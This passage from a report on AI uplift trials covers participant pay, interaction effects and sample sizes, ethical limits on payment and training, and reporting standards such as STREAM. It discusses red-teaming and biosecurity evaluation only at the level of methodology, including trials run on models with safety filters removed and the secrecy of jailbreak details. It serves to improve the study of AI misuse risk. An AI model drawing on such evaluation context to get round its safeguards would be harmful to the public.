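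| | Flat pay, no AI | Flat pay, AI | Bonus, no AI | Bonus, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 50% | 72% |

With flat pay, AI adds 10 percentage points for novices and 20 for experts. With a bonus, it adds 18 and 22. The bonus therefore increases uplift by 8 points among novices and 2 among experts. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that one factor changes the effect of another.

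Experts gain more from AI in percentage points, but with flat pay AI multiplies a novice's odds by about 3.4 and an expert's by 2.25. The organiser should therefore choose the measure before the trial, so that people can't later pick whichever one supports their view of who gains more.

Detecting an interaction between AI and pay takes a large sample. In a trial with *N* people, half with AI and half without, the variance of the estimated effect of AI is 4*σ*² / *N*, where *σ*² is the variance of individual results. Estimating the interaction means comparing four groups of *N* / 4 people, so the variance of that estimate is 16*σ*² / *N*, four times as large. If the interaction is as large as the average effect of AI, detecting it takes about four times the sample. If it is half as large, it takes about sixteen times the sample, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect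 it.

| What the trial needs to detect | People needed at the 5% threshold | At the 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 20 points on average | 158 | About 270 |
| AI adds 10 points with flat pay and 30 with a bonus | About 630 | About 1,070 |
| AI adds 15 points with flat pay and 25 with a bonus | About 2,500 | About 4,300 |

These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the last column uses the stricter threshold that the guidelines recommend for novel claims. The same arithmetic applies to testing whether AI's effect differs between novices and experts, if half the participants are experts. A trial just large enough to detect the average effect has only a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size, and an 11% chance if the difference is half as large. Finding no such difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

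Few organisers could recruit more than 1,000 experts, so it is more realistic for several to randomise the same bonus in their own smaller trials and combine the results. The guidelines already ask researchers to use consistent measures and share data so that others can combine results. A reference task would further reduce the number of participants needed.

The organiser should tell people about the bonus only after they have enrolled. If the advertisement offered it, different people might join the bonus group, and the trial could not separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who joins. Experts and novices may also need different amounts, since £100 could be a day's wages for a student and an hour's for a consultant. Offering both groups the same multiple of their usual hourly pay would make the comparison fairer.

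### Ethical limits on pay and training

Organisers may want to offer volunteers a lot of money to make them as determined as an attacker. Research ethics boards worry that a very large payment could be an undue inducement, one that leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Someone who badly needs money might hide a health condition to get into a laboratory study. A large bonus for success could also encourage participants to rush or ignore safety rules. McCaslin and colleagues note that laboratory tasks carry a higher risk of injury, and recommend submitting plans to an ethics board and appointing expert advisers.

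Organisers can pay testers a fair wage for the hours they have worked even if they withdraw, and cancel the bonus for anyone who breaks a safety rule. They can also limit the total payment by offering a large bonus for one randomly chosen task out of several, although this may motivate people less than a bonus of that size for every task. Low pay is an ethical problem too. *Incentive-Tuning* found only a few studies that explicitly based their rates on a minimum wage or a platform's recommendation.

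Training also carries a risk, because participants keep their skills after the study. Aum Shinrikyo seems to have lacked the hands-on skill that a long laboratory course teaches. A trial that turned novices into competent practitioners could therefore create some of the risk it was designed to measure. Organisers can reduce this danger by using harmless materials, teaching only general skills, such as how to question a chatbot, and dividing tasks so that nobody learns the whole process. They can teach red-teamers methods that developers have already blocked.

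Each of these precautions makes the study less realistic. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a harmless substitute may not perfectly represent the real threat. Recruiting only people with a security clearance would lower the risk of training the wrong person, but they may know far more about the subject than many attackers.

If the AI system had its safety filters removed for the trial, giving the control arm access to it after the study would be irresponsible, because more people would then have an unfiltered system. The guidelines suggest offering AI access afterwards, a common ethical recommendation, so that members of the control arm don't miss out. The organiser could offer them the public version instead.

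### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM and the 33 guidelines from May 2026 both call for researchers to describe participants' expertise, but they are much weaker on pay. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM's 28 criteria mainly for benchmarks. Under these criteria, a developer that compares an AI system's score with people's scores must report those people's qualifications, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it recruited and motivated them and how much time they actually spent.

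In an appendix of provisional advice on uplift trials, STREAM warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. It suggests hourly pay suited to participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. But the appendix's list of what to report omits pay. Reporting pay is not among the 33 guidelines either, although an appendix mentions incentives as one reason a result may not apply elsewhere. Readers might find the payment terms in the study materials that the guidelines recommend sharing.

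| Information about participants | McCaslin and colleagues, human baselines | McCaslin and colleagues, uplift trials | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field expertise | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Experience with AI | Not listed | Recommended | Required |
| Time allowed | Required | Not listed | Timing of the study |
| Time spent or effort | For full credit | Not listed | Required |
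| Form and amount of pay | Incentives, for full credit | Not listed | Not listed |

Reports may need to give the size of an incentive, so that readers can judge whether it is large enough. STREAM's example of good reporting describes imaginary experts who earn $200 an hour, with a bonus of $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% and $200 for above 80%. If each expert gets only the highest bonus they qualify for, someone on 62% would gain $50, or 15 minutes' pay, by reaching the next level. The example meets STREAM's standard, but the bonus may be too small to satisfy Smith's dominance condition.

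*Incentive-Tuning* offers a template for recording how researchers chose their payments, and a public collection for sharing the details. It was designed for studies with online workers, but organisers of uplift trials could use it. Outsiders can also grade published reports against a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with one such checklist, STREAM.

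For an uplift trial, a useful disclosure would include:

- the form and amount of pay, when participants learned the terms, and how much each arm actually earned;
- scores on the screening test, the AI test and the reference task, by arm;
- the hours allowed and the spread of hours worked.

A red-teaming report should give each tester's hours and successes without naming the testers, and state how many people the organiser invited and how many took part.

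Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep the details of a biological task or a jailbreak secret. STREAM lets them show sensitive material to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the material. Knowing participants' hourly pay and bonuses would seldom help an attacker, so security is rarely a good reason to leave these figures out of the report.
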